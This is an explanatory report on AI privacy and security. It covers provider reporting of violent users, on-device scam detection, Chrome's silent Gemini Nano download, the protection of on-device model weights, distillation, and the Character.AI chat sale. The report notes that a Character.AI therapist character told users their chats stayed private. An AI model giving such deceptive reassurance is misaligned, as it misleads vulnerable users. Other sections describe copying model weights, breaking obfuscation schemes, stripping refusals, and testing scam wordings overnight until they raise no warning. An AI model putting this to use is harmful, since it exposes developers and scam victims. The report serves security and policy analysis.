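The case for wider reporting is that a provider may be the only one who knows a person is talking about an attack, but has little ability to judge how serious they are. The police can find out whether the person has access to guns, has threatened anyone before or is already known to mental health services. A message that looks vague to an OpenAI employee might look urgent next to that information. Waiting until a threat is imminent also leaves very little time to act, and people planning violence may not tell the chatbot when they intend to do it.

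Supporters can also point out that if a provider reviews private conversations and closes accounts for violence, the user has already lost that privacy, whether or not the review helps anyone else.

Privacy advocates have long objected to automated reporting of people's private messages, and several of their arguments apply here, including the one about false alarms. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its classifier flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 50,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 80 of the real ones, the police get 580 names, 500 of which belong to innocent people. These numbers are invented, but some version of the problem is unavoidable when a service is this large and attackers are this rare.

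Unnecessary police visits can do harm, though some people will think 500 of them are justified for a chance to stop 80 attacks. OpenAI cited the distress such visits cause as one reason for not reporting too much. An armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end badly, and a novelist or a frightened victim of abuse may write things that look alarming out of context.

People may also be less willing to confide in a chatbot if the conversation could go to the police. Someone with violent thoughts who wants help might otherwise turn to a chatbot because it isn't a person. It's hard to know how many people this would affect, or how much the chatbot would have helped them.

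ChatGPT has users in many countries, and a system built to report threats to police in Canada could come under pressure to report dissent elsewhere. The Chinese user in OpenAI's report described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. A provider that keeps conversations longer to support police referrals also has more to hand over when a government demands it.

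A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. A provider could report a person only when a human reviewer finds something specific, such as a named target or signs that the person is acquiring a weapon, even if no attack is imminent. It could also publish how many people it reports in each country and, where the police will say, how many reports were justified. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether a threshold is too high or too low.

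Any wider rule will also push some people toward models they can use where no one can report them, either on their own computers or on servers whose operators have given up the ability to read requests. Someone carefully planning an attack has the most reason to switch. People who act on impulse, or who don't expect anyone else to read their chats, are more likely to keep using services whose provider can read their requests.

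## Scam detection that runs on the phone

When someone writes scam messages with a model on their own computer, no provider sees the requests, but the messages still have to reach a victim. Google uses small models that run on Android phones and in Chrome to look for scams on the recipient's device. This can work no matter where the scammer's model runs, and against scammers who don't use AI.

### Calls, texts and web pages

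Google (2024) launched Scam Detection for phone calls as a beta that November. It runs only on calls that could be scams, and never on calls with people in the owner's contacts. On a Pixel 9 or newer, Gemini Nano analyzes the conversation as it happens, while older Pixels use smaller models. If a caller asks for gift cards to pay for a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning with a button to end the call. Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the phone doesn't store the audio or a transcript, or send them anywhere. The phone also beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes, so that the other person, who may be a scammer, knows the feature is on.

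Sharma (2026) reports in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* that scam call detection now works on eligible Pixels in 15 markets, most recently Singapore, Indonesia and Poland. Some Samsung Galaxy phones have it in the United States, Canada, India and Japan. On the Pixel 11 in the United States, Gemini Nano can also answer a call from an unknown number and ask follow-up questions if the caller is vague, while the owner reads a live transcript.

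Scam Detection in Google Messages checks texts from people who aren't in the user's contacts. It looks for conversations that start harmlessly and turn into fraud, such as a fake job offer or a romance that leads to a fake investment. The user sees a warning and can dismiss it, or report and block the sender. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* (February 2026) says the feature had reached more than 20 countries, and Sharma reports that India and Japan are now getting it. In February, only the newest expensive phones in the United States, Canada and Britain used Gemini Nano for Scam Detection.

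Google has also started checking notifications from other chat apps. This began on Pixels, and *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026) lists eight more brands due to get the feature, including Xiaomi, Motorola and OPPO.

Chrome's version targets tech support scams, in which a web page shows a fake virus warning to make people pay for help or hand over control of their computer. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, describe how it works:

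1. The user opens a page that does something typical of these scams, such as taking control of the keyboard.
2. Chrome gives the page's contents to Gemini Nano, which extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose.
3. Chrome sends those signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites.
4. Safe Browsing combines them with other information about the site. If it decides that the page is probably a scam, Chrome shows a warning.

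| Feature | Default | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | Off | Nothing |
| Google Messages | On | Nothing, unless the user reports a sender |
| Google Messages with Enhanced Protection | Off | Context from conversations with unknown senders |
| Notifications from other chat apps | On | Nothing, unless the user shares a message |
| Chrome with Enhanced Protection | Off | Gemini Nano's signals about the page |

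When a user reports a sender in Google Messages, Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages. Google told The Stack that it uses only user-flagged messages to improve its models. Scams that neither the phone nor its owner recognizes therefore don't help Google improve them.

### No independent measure of accuracy

Google hasn't published how many real scams these features catch or how often they raise false alarms, although it has published many other figures. Nobody outside Google appears to have published those rates either.

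In October 2024, Google (2024) said that Google Messages protected users from 2 billion suspicious messages a month. A year later, Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek (2025), in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, put the total for calls and messages at over 10 billion a month. That figure counts every time Android blocked something or warned someone, so it includes ordinary spam filtering and any false alarms. They also report that Google blocked over 100 million suspicious numbers from using RCS, the successor to SMS, in one month, but that happened before the messages could reach a phone. Another feature, which looks for callers impersonating the owner's contacts, has flagged more than a million suspected fake calls since June 2026, but nobody has said how many were fake.

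Farafonova and colleagues also describe a survey of 5,100 people in the United States, India and Brazil, which Google ran with the polling company YouGov. Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report no scam texts in the previous week, and Pixel users were 96% more likely. iPhone users were 65% more likely than Android users to report three or more scam texts. But iPhone and Android owners differ in many ways that affect how many scams they receive. Older filters also probably stopped most of the texts that never arrived.

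Counterpoint Research compared phones and found AI-powered protections in ten areas on Android and two on iPhones. Leviathan Security Group scored the Pixel 10 Pro's protections at 31 out of 33 points and the iPhone 17 Pro's at 23.25. Google commissioned the Leviathan comparison, as *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (Leviathan Security Group, 2025) acknowledges. Both comparisons mainly show which features a phone has. In *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026), Google cites an October 2026 Leviathan evaluation as showing that Android still has the best built-in scam protection.

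Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* says that Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode keeps users "twice as safe" from phishing and other scams as the standard mode. This is Google's own figure, and it covers everything in Enhanced Protection, so Gemini Nano's share is unknown.

Journalists got worse results when they tested the call feature. For Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024), a reporter had a colleague call him from a hidden number and pretend to be his bank, offer him a prize in return for gift cards, and ask him to wire money abroad. The phone never warned him, even when he read out his Social Security number. Google then supplied a script that was supposed to trigger the alert, but the script worked in only one of two tries. Techlicious also staged scam calls and got no warning. The testers weren't professional scammers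 and were using an early version, so their results are weak evidence of how well the feature works now.

Google told Android Authority that it prefers to warn people only when it has little doubt, because they would learn to ignore frequent false alarms. Academic tests of other systems suggest that false alarms are a real problem. In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), three of five language models caught every scam call in the test, but they raised more false alarms when they judged a call in progress than when they had the whole transcript. A likely reason is that a scammer posing as a bank tries to begin the call as the bank would. Another system, described in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), wrongly flagged 5 of 76 harmless conversations (6.6%) that began like scams. It did worst on messages to a wrong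 number, flagging 2 of 10.

Ordinary calls should cause fewer false alarms than conversations chosen to look suspicious. Suppose the false alarm rate is a tenth as high, 0.66%, and 5 of every 1,000 calls the phone checks are scams. A detector that caught all five would also raise about seven false alarms, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Google can reduce that share by requiring stronger evidence before the phone gives a warning, but then the phone will miss more scams.

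### Why it matters where detection runs

A scam warning is useful only if it arrives before the victim pays, so a detector running on a server would need live audio from private calls, including the voices of callers who never agreed to this. Few people would accept that, and it could be illegal in places where everyone on a call must consent to a recording. Google leaves its scam detection feature off by default even though all the processing happens on the phone.

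Local inference helps with web pages for a different reason, which is that a model in the browser can read the page the user sees. Bawa and colleagues report that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so it may be gone before Google's own software visits it. Some sites also show that software a harmless page.

Text messages are a weaker case for local processing, and Google has already moved some of the work to servers. Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*, reported in late October that the mode was reaching users. When users turn it on, larger Gemini models in Google's data centers assess conversations with unknown senders. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, explains that these models run on Private AI Compute, Google's form of private cloud inference, which Google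 says prevents even Google from accessing the messages. On the newest phones, the mode also uses Gemini Nano to check unfamiliar links before the user opens them.

If enough people trust such servers with their messages, Google may eventually offer the same for calls. For now, detecting scam calls depends on a model that fits on the phone.

### Could local detection replace provider monitoring?

Local detection could replace a small part of provider monitoring, mostly the part that deals with fraud. Providers monitor their own users to protect other people, whereas Scam Detection protects the phone's owner, who therefore has a reason to keep it on. It can catch a scam text that someone wrote with a downloaded model, which no provider could have seen. But it doesn't help with a break-in at a company, because the attacker's messages don't go to anyone's phone.

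A provider can also combine signals from many accounts, whereas each phone has only its own calls. If a scammer calls 1,000 people with the same story, each phone analyzes its call separately, and detecting the scam on one phone doesn't protect the others. Chrome avoids this problem by sending its findings to Safe Browsing. Google adds newly discovered scam sites to its blocklists, which also protect people who haven't turned on Enhanced Protection.

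Sharing detections can make a mediocre detector much more useful. Suppose 500 people visit a scam page and the local model recognizes it for one in ten of them. Without sharing, about 50 people get a warning. The first detection would come around the tenth visitor on average, and if it immediately put the page on a shared list, nearly everyone after that would get a warning. In practice the list takes time to update, which is a serious problem when sites last only minutes. Sharing also gives Google some information about the pages people visit.

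An owner can turn off call detection permanently or for a single call. That seems right for a feature that protects the owner, although a scammer could try to talk a victim into turning it off. Android already blocks some other risky changes during calls with unknown numbers, such as disabling its malware scanner. However, a detector that the user can turn off is nearly useless for stopping misuse by the user, because people like the hackers who used Claude for espionage would turn it off before they started.

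A phone maker could instead build a detector that reports to the company and that the owner can't easily remove. Apple once tried to do this with photos.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The system used hashes, which are short codes computed from each photo, rather than a language model. Resizing a photo wasn't meant to change its hash. The phone compared each photo's hash with those of known abuse images and attached an encrypted record of the result to the upload.

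Neither the owner nor Apple could read an individual result. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt the matching records, and its employees would look at small copies of those photos. If they confirmed the matches, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organization that passes such reports to the police. An owner could avoid the scan only by not using iCloud Photos. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

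Child protection groups welcomed the plan. Apple had made 265 reports to the center in 2020, while Facebook had made more than 20 million. Supporters also argued that the plan was better for privacy than the usual method. Other companies already scanned uploaded photos on their servers, where they could read all of them, but Apple would have learned nothing about accounts below the threshold. The system might also have let Apple encrypt everyone's other photos so that the company couldn't read them, though it didn't promise this.

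More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan because they feared that governments would order it to search for other things, such as political images. The list of hashes was encrypted, so owners couldn't check what their phones were searching for. Apple said it would refuse such government orders and would use only hashes that child protection organizations in at least two countries had supplied. Critics replied that Apple has to obey the law wherever it sells phones. They added that a server can scan only what people upload, while a phone can scan any file stored on it, and only Apple's policy limited the scan to uploads.

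Within two weeks, programmers had extracted an early version of the hashing software from iPhones and produced two unrelated images with the same hash. Apple said this wasn't the final version and that its servers would run a second check. It paused the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 Apple defended that decision by arguing, as its critics had, that scanning for one kind of content opens the way to mass surveillance. Abuse survivors sued the company in 2024 for not carrying out the plan.

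The critics' argument is stronger than the technical objections because better software wouldn't resolve it, and it also applies to scam detection. When Google demonstrated the call feature in May 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, warned that software that detects scams could soon detect people seeking reproductive care. Google's feature differs greatly from Apple's plan because it warns only the owner, but an update could change that.

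A phone maker that wanted its built-in language model to report dangerous requests would find that harder to justify than Apple found its own system. Apple's system looked for copies of images that people had already identified as illegal. A guardrail model has to judge text nobody has seen before, so it would make far more mistakes.

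## Gemini Nano in Chrome and the copying of model weights

Chrome's scam detection needs a copy of Gemini Nano on the user's computer. In spring 2026, a privacy researcher found that Chrome had installed a copy on his computer without asking, and a dispute about consent followed. The file also poses a risk to Google, because someone who has a model's weights on their disk may be able to copy them.

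### An installation without a prompt

Alexander Hanff writes about privacy law on the blog That Privacy Guy. On April 23, 2026, he created a new Chrome profile (a separate set of settings and browsing data) on a Mac for a privacy audit of 100 websites. A program kept each page open for five minutes, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. By April 29, the profile contained 4 GB of files that he hadn't asked for.

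macOS logs every file that a program creates, changes or deletes, so Hanff could look up when they had arrived. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* puts the installation on the afternoon of April 24. It took 14 minutes and 28 seconds and ran in the background. Nearly all of the 4 GB was a single file with the weights of Gemini Nano. Chrome had also registered some smaller models for checking text and routing prompts, and it had looked at the Mac's memory and graphics chip to decide whether the computer was suitable.

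Hanff published his findings on May 4, according to PPC Land. He cited reports from Windows users who had deleted the file, only for Chrome to download it again. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirms this on a Mac, where the file came back several minutes after a reporter deleted it. But the reporter didn't find it on a second Mac or on a colleague's laptop, and heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* reports that none of the German outlet's test systems had it. So Chrome doesn't install the model on every computer. Hanff's middle estimate of 500 million computers is one of three round numbers he chose for illustration.

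Google's documentation may explain the mixed results. According to heise online, Chrome normally downloads the model when a website first calls one of the browser's AI functions. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* says that if a profile is new and scam detection is active, a website can trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's profile was a day old and was visiting 100 websites, so one of them could have triggered the download in either way. Hanff blames an internal Chrome setting that enables background downloads. In all of these cases, the user did nothing to request the model.

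### Hanff's legal argument

Hanff relies mainly on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. It requires a company to get a user's consent before storing information on their device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Hanff argues that the weights are stored information, that nobody consented to them, and that the exception doesn't apply because Chrome works without the file. He reaches the same conclusion under British law.

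Google could argue that people who install Chrome accept frequent updates that write new files without asking about each one. This is a good argument for a security patch, but a less convincing one for a 4 GB model that runs features the user may never open. Scam detection would be the best justification, since it helps even people who don't know it exists. But Chrome uses Gemini Nano to detect scams only for people who have turned on Enhanced Protection, which is off by default.

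Hanff's second argument, under the EU's general data protection law (the GDPR), seems weaker because that law covers personal data, and a model's weights aren't data about the computer's owner. He bases the argument instead on Chrome's check of the hardware, which he likens to the profiling advertisers use to track people, and on whatever users later type into the model.

As of late November 2026, no regulator appears to have taken public action over the Chrome download. The closest thing to an official response concerns Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. On That Privacy Guy, Hanff writes that he complained to Malta's data protection commissioner in April that the app had added files to his computer without consent. He says the commissioner replied that the ePrivacy rules don't protect people in Malta against technology companies based elsewhere. Hanff disputes this. If the commissioner is right,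 people in Malta couldn't use those rules against Google either, unless it was established there.

### Google's reply and later changes

Google responded on May 6 in a statement that appears in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). The company said it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model uninstalls automatically when a computer runs low on resources. It also said it began giving users a switch in Chrome's settings in February 2026 that removes the model and stops further downloads.

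Engadget points out that Hanff seems to have missed this switch. But not everyone had it. Android Authority's reporter couldn't find it on a Mac, nor could heise online on its test systems. Hanff found that one internal setting controlled both the background download and the appearance of the switch. If he is right, the download could start before the user had a way to refuse it.

The statement that Google had offered the model since 2024 is true, but it omits changes in the model's size and in how people got it. *Chrome Prompt Playground* (Willison, 2024) describes the model in July 2024 as about 1.7 GB, available only with a test version of Chrome, and switched on by hand, so the people who got it had sought it out. By 2026, the model was more than twice as large, and Chrome was installing it for people who had not looked for it.

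Google also removed a claim from the text beside the switch, according to That Privacy Guy. The earlier version said that Chrome can use models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". Hanff suspects that the claim was false, that Google is about to start sending data, or that its lawyers didn't want to defend the wording. The first explanation has some support. With Enhanced Protection on, Chrome sends Gemini Nano's findings about a suspicious page to Google, so the claim was too broad unless Google doesn't count those findings as the user's data.

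In June, Google was testing a version of Chrome that downloads the model only after someone uses an AI feature. *Chrome nie zje już cennej pamięci. Google da wybór* (Spider's Web, 2026) notes that this version still wouldn't ask for permission, so an accidental click on an AI feature could start the download. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (Kerns, 2026) reported in August that Google now asks for about 20 GB of free space on its help page, although the installed models still take up only about 4 GB. The page also warns that deleting the files by hand doesn't prevent another download.

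Hanff proposed a simpler solution, a dialog with two buttons before the first download. Some people would refuse and lose features that might have protected them, but that seems acceptable if it lets people decide what goes on their own disk. Asking first also needn't delay fixes. Chrome checks for new versions of Gemini Nano whenever it starts, so a user could agree once to having the model and then get corrections automatically.

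Hanff also complains about energy use and a button. He estimates that a single download causes 0.06 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, or 30,000 tonnes if 500 million computers receive the file. heise online finds the alarm exaggerated, since streaming one film causes about the same emissions as one download.

The "AI Mode" button in Chrome 147's address bar is the more serious problem for privacy, because anything typed there goes to a model on Google's servers, not to the model on the computer. Someone who has heard that Chrome now contains its own AI could easily paste in a hospital letter and assume it stays on their laptop.

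### How exposed the weights are

A device has to store any model that it runs, and in 2024 people posted copies of an early Gemini Nano publicly.

Most computer crime targets someone else's machine, but a person who wants to extract the model weights from an app can install it on their own phone and take as long as they like. In *SoK*, a July 2026 survey of research on AI security in mobile apps, Huang, Zheng and colleagues therefore consider attacks on the stored model more practical than attacks that depend on controlling the inputs or behavior of a victim's phone.

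Many developers seem to have made model weights easy to copy. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study as finding that most mobile apps left their models completely unprotected. The other apps encrypted the model file but still exposed the weights while the model was running.

One experiment in the survey tested THEMIS, a tool that marks a model inside a finished app so that its developer can later prove ownership. The tool has to read the model and change some of its weights. It worked on 327 of 403 AI apps from Google Play, or 81%. Most of the failures came from apps that resisted modification or encrypted their models in a way the tool didn't recognize. An outsider who can read and change an app's model in this way could also copy it.

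These results may not carry over to Gemini Nano or Apple's models. Huang and colleagues note that most research in this area has looked at image recognition, where the model may be a few megabytes and the developer may have no security staff. Google and Apple control the operating system as well as the model, so they have more ways to protect the model. Models are harder to protect in Chrome than on Android because Chrome also runs on Windows and Macs, where Google doesn't control the rest of the system.

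Huang and colleagues also stress that finding a model on a device is only the first step. Some developers use their own encryption and file formats, so an attacker who gets the file may still be unable to turn it into a working model.

### What encryption and disguises achieve

Encryption is the obvious defense and takes little time. In tests that Wang and colleagues ran on a small computer board, decrypting 8 GB of weights took 0.9 seconds. Encryption protects the file in storage, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them. While the model runs, the readable weights are in ordinary memory on a machine the attacker may control.

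Obfuscation stores the model in a scrambled form that still produces the right answers but is meant to make the weights hard to understand, even for someone who can see them. The survey reports mixed results. DynaMO, one such method, reduced the share of weights that an attack recovered from 98.8% to 52.5%, but used 28% more memory. The same percentage of a 4 GB language model would be more than a gigabyte, though the figure comes from small models and may not hold for large ones. An earlier method added only about 1% to the running time and about 20% to memory, but the DynaMO paper showed that it was still vulnerable.

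Huang and colleagues give a general reason why obfuscation can't fully protect a model. When an authorized user runs the model, the scrambled parts must together produce exactly what the original would have, so the information needed to undo the scrambling is somewhere on the device.

Developers can also tie a model to its app. A tool called MMGuard does this with a key, and a copied model gives useless answers without it. Starting the model took 50 to 69% longer, about half a second on average. MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of the 43 apps in its test. But the code that checks the key also runs on the phone, so someone who controls the phone can study or change that code.

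### Moving the weights into protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor, isolated by hardware, that the main operating system can't read. Many phones have one and use it for small, sensitive jobs. In principle it fixes the weakness of encryption, because the device can decrypt the weights inside the protected area and never expose them to the rest of the system. But phone makers didn't design these areas for language models, which need a lot of memory and a fast chip.

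Some researchers have therefore tried to split the work. The protected area disguises the weights and sends them to the fast, unprotected chip, which does the heavy multiplication. The protected area then removes the disguise from the result. Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the input is 5. The protected area multiplies the weight by 7 and sends 21 to the fast chip, which multiplies it by 5 and returns 105. The protected area divides by 7 to get 15, the product of 3 and 5, without the 3 ever leaving the protected area.

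Real models have billions of weights, so the disguise must take little computation to remove, which limits how secure it can be. Adding a different random number to every weight would hide them very well, but correcting the result would take the protected area as much work as doing the original multiplication itself. Practical schemes use simpler disguises, such as multiplying a whole column of weights by one number or shuffling the columns, but these leave patterns in the disguised weights.

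*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the disguises in a number of published schemes are all combinations of four simple operations, and that all such combinations share a weakness. The attack it describes produced close imitations of models that these schemes were supposed to protect. One of these schemes was ArrowCloak, which researchers had designed in 2025 to fix a weakness in earlier schemes. The July survey had credited ArrowCloak with improving protection 6.5 times.

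The attack doesn't recover every weight exactly, and it assumes that the developer made the secret model by further training a public one, though this is common. Zhou and colleagues also propose adding two new operations to protect the weights. In tests on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, these made the attacker's copy on average only about as good as one built without seeing the weights. They don't claim that this defense is secure in general, and they tested it only against their existing attack, not against one designed to defeat it. Given how earlier schemes have fared, it would be unwise to rely on it yet.

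The alternative is to keep the whole model inside the protected area. Wang and colleagues first tested this without any special preparation, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Setup took 11.6 seconds. Reading a 512-token prompt took another 164 seconds, because the protected area couldn't use the part of the chip that speeds up AI work. A user would wait almost three minutes for a phone to start summarizing a page of text, which is too long to be practical.

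Their system, TZ-LLM, removes most of this delay. It loads and decrypts the next weights while the processor works with the previous ones, and lets the protected area borrow the AI chip for short periods. Compared with running the model unprotected, the first word of the answer came 5.2 to 28.3% later on average, depending on the model and the test. At the high end of that range, a two-second wait would become about 2.6 seconds. The rest of the answer came 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly.

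These figures probably make the protected version look a little better than it is. Wang and colleagues also loaded the weights step by step in the unprotected version, but a phone with spare memory could keep them loaded and start faster. They also tested on a development board rather than a commercial phone. Huang and colleagues describe a similar system, FlexServe, meant to protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the core of the operating system.

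| Defense | Result in tests | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| DynaMO, scrambled weights | Attack recovered 53% of weights instead of 99% | 28% more memory |
| MMGuard, key tied to the app | Copied model gives useless answers | Model takes 50 to 69% longer to start |
| ArrowCloak, disguised weights on the fast chip | Broken in September 2026 | About 46% more time than without the disguise |
| TZ-LLM, whole model in protected hardware | Operating system can't read the weights | First word 5 to 28% later, the rest 1 to 5% slower |

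Even TZ-LLM doesn't defend against someone who physically tampers with the memory chips, because the protected area in these processors doesn't encrypt its memory. Such tampering takes equipment and skill, so TZ-LLM would still protect the weights much better than storing them in a file that anyone can open.

Adding less than a third to the waiting time seems reasonable to protect a valuable model. The bigger obstacle is that app developers can't easily buy or download such protection. According to Huang and colleagues, it would need support from many chips, file formats and programming tools, and no widely used system provides it. For now, only companies that control both the hardware and the operating system could realistically offer it.

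### What a copy is worth to an attacker

A copy of the weights gives an attacker the developer's property, a model without its safeguards, and a way to test attacks without being observed. The value of these depends heavily on the model.

Copied weights matter most to a competitor. Training a model can cost millions of dollars, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a thief gets the weights for almost nothing. But Google's loss from a copy of Gemini Nano is limited because it gives away the closely related Gemma 4. A company that built its product on stolen Nano weights would risk a lawsuit to get a slightly different version of a free model. Apple might lose more, since it hasn't published its device models and its way of fitting 20 billion parameters onto a phone is unusual, but open-weight models of that size already exist.

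Someone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, by leaving out the guardrail models and training away the refusals. This would be the most dangerous consequence of a leak if the model could give real help with a serious attack. A phone model can't give much help of that kind yet, and a person who wants an unrestricted small model can start from Gemma or Qwen without stealing anything.

For testing attacks, however, a similar public model isn't quite as good as the real one. A scammer with a copy of the model that detects scams on Android phones could have a computer try thousands of wordings overnight and keep the ones that raise no warning. Millions of phones run the same model, so a wording that works on one will probably work on many. Google would see none of the failed attempts and might learn of the problem only when victims report it.

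Preventing copies would slow this down but wouldn't stop it, because the scammer could also buy a phone and test the messages on it. An exact copy isn't always necessary, either. The July survey describes an experiment in which researchers fooled the models in 38 of 53 Android apps using similar models they had built from public ones. Huang and colleagues caution that such attacks are often impractical, because a phone's owner normally decides what its camera or microphone picks up. Scam detection is an exception, because the scammer writes the message that the model reads.

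Honest researchers benefit from access to the model for the same reason. They could measure how many scams the detector misses, a figure Google hasn't published, or check whether compression has weakened a model's refusals. A vendor that blocks access to its weights makes these tests harder unless it gives outsiders another way to run them.

Strong protection for a model like Gemini Nano would therefore prevent rather little harm today. The case for it will strengthen as phones become able to run models that could help with serious crimes, or if a vendor installs a model on phones that is well ahead of any model with public weights. Until protected hardware is widely used, a company would be sensible to assume that any model it installs on customers' devices may become public. It should keep a model on a server if it would not be willing to publish the weights.

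### Distillation from hosted models

A hosted provider never sends its weights to users. Someone who wants them has to break into the provider's systems or get help from an employee, and either is much harder than opening a file on one's own laptop. But a rival can still use the model's answers for distillation.

The rival first writes many prompts covering the skills it wants, such as programming or solving math problems. It sends them to the hosted model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights from the original and usually performs worse, especially on anything the prompts didn't cover. Copying can still save the rival a lot of research, because someone else has already worked out what good answers look like.

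Distillation on a useful scale is hard to hide. Suppose a rival wants a million answers, and an account can send 200 requests a day without attracting attention. One account would need almost 14 years. A thousand accounts would need five days, but if they all sent carefully varied math problems all day, they wouldn't look much like ordinary customers. Providers can detect this pattern by monitoring requests, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported large distillation campaigns against Claude.

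A provider can respond by closing accounts, limiting how much each customer can send, or checking more carefully who its customers are. Each measure also affects honest users. A company that tests a hosted model on 100,000 of its own documents may look a lot like one that is breaking the rules by collecting training data.

Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the rival trains on answers that solve programming problems and discards the refusals, its model may become better at writing software without becoming more careful about malware. If the rival then publishes the weights, the original provider's monitoring no longer helps.

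Someone could also distill Gemini Nano on a home computer, where no provider would count the requests, but there is little reason to because better models are available to distill. An imperfect imitation of a leading hosted model is probably worth more to a rival than a perfect copy of a small one. However, the hosted model's provider can interrupt distillation by closing the rival's accounts, which leaves the rival with only the answers it has already collected. Someone who copies a model from a laptop gets all of it at once.

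## Stored chats at Character.AI and screen records in Microsoft Recall

Users have more reason to worry about copies of what they type than about copies of model weights, which worry developers. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, kept their conversations on its servers and went bankrupt in October 2026. Microsoft's Recall keeps private material on the user's computer. It saves a screenshot every few seconds so the user can later search for something they had on screen. Recall uses local AI models to read the text in the screenshots and find the ones that match a description, though it isn't a chatbot.

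Which place is safer depends on who might want the data.

| Threat | Where it is worse | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company misuses the data | Server | The company already has a readable copy |
| A court orders someone to hand it over | Server, mostly | One order can cover millions of people who have nothing to do with the case |
| A breach exposes many users at once | Server | One mistake can open the whole archive |
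| Malware infects one device | Device | Malware may find months of records there |
| A partner or employer has access to the device | Device | They may know the PIN or own the machine |

### Character.AI's chats go up for sale

People talk to Character.AI's characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Its 12 million monthly users typically spend two hours a day on the service, according to a filing by the Justice Department's bankruptcy office cited in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

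Some of the characters presented themselves as therapists or doctors, and users told them about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Other chats were sexually explicit, including some with children. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that the company links each chat to the user's profile and IP address and, if it has flagged the user, to a risk score.

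Many users probably thought these conversations were confidential. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested a therapist character, it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A language model can produce that sentence whatever the company does with the chat, because it's the sort of thing a therapist would say.

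The company's written privacy policy was harder to interpret. In it, Character.AI told users that it didn't sell their personal information for money, but the policy also allowed the company to transfer it if someone bought the business. Smalley reports that Character.AI updated the policy on July 1, when it was already looking for a buyer. The bankruptcy office wanted to know how earlier versions had covered a sale and how the company had told users about the changes.

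Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In mid-November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bidder for the auction. The bidder offered $10 million for the app and its user data, or less than 50 cents per American account.

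### Why 42 attorneys general objected

The contract would have moved the chats without asking users again, and the company's privacy promises would have ended when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. The Illinois Attorney General lists their main objections:

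- The buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete a user's data on request, and nothing limited what it could do with the chats.
- It could later transfer the chats to an affiliate or sell them on, and nobody outside the deal would have to hear about it.
- Under federal law, a company needs a parent's verified consent before it shares a younger child's personal details (the age limit is 13). More than 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts belonged to registered minors.
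- Character.AI had told bidders about its safety failures and legal risks but hadn't given the court the same information.
- The contract didn't name the bidder's owners, and it allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn.

The attorneys general also argued that the chatbot service appeared to break state consumer protection laws, so a buyer might acquire an illegal business.

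They got some of what they wanted. The judge let the bid open the auction only if Character.AI named the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Oregon's attorney general had already announced a court-appointed monitor for the chat data, called a privacy ombudsman, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*. The ombudsman must identify problems and propose protections before any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

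### What the December auction covers

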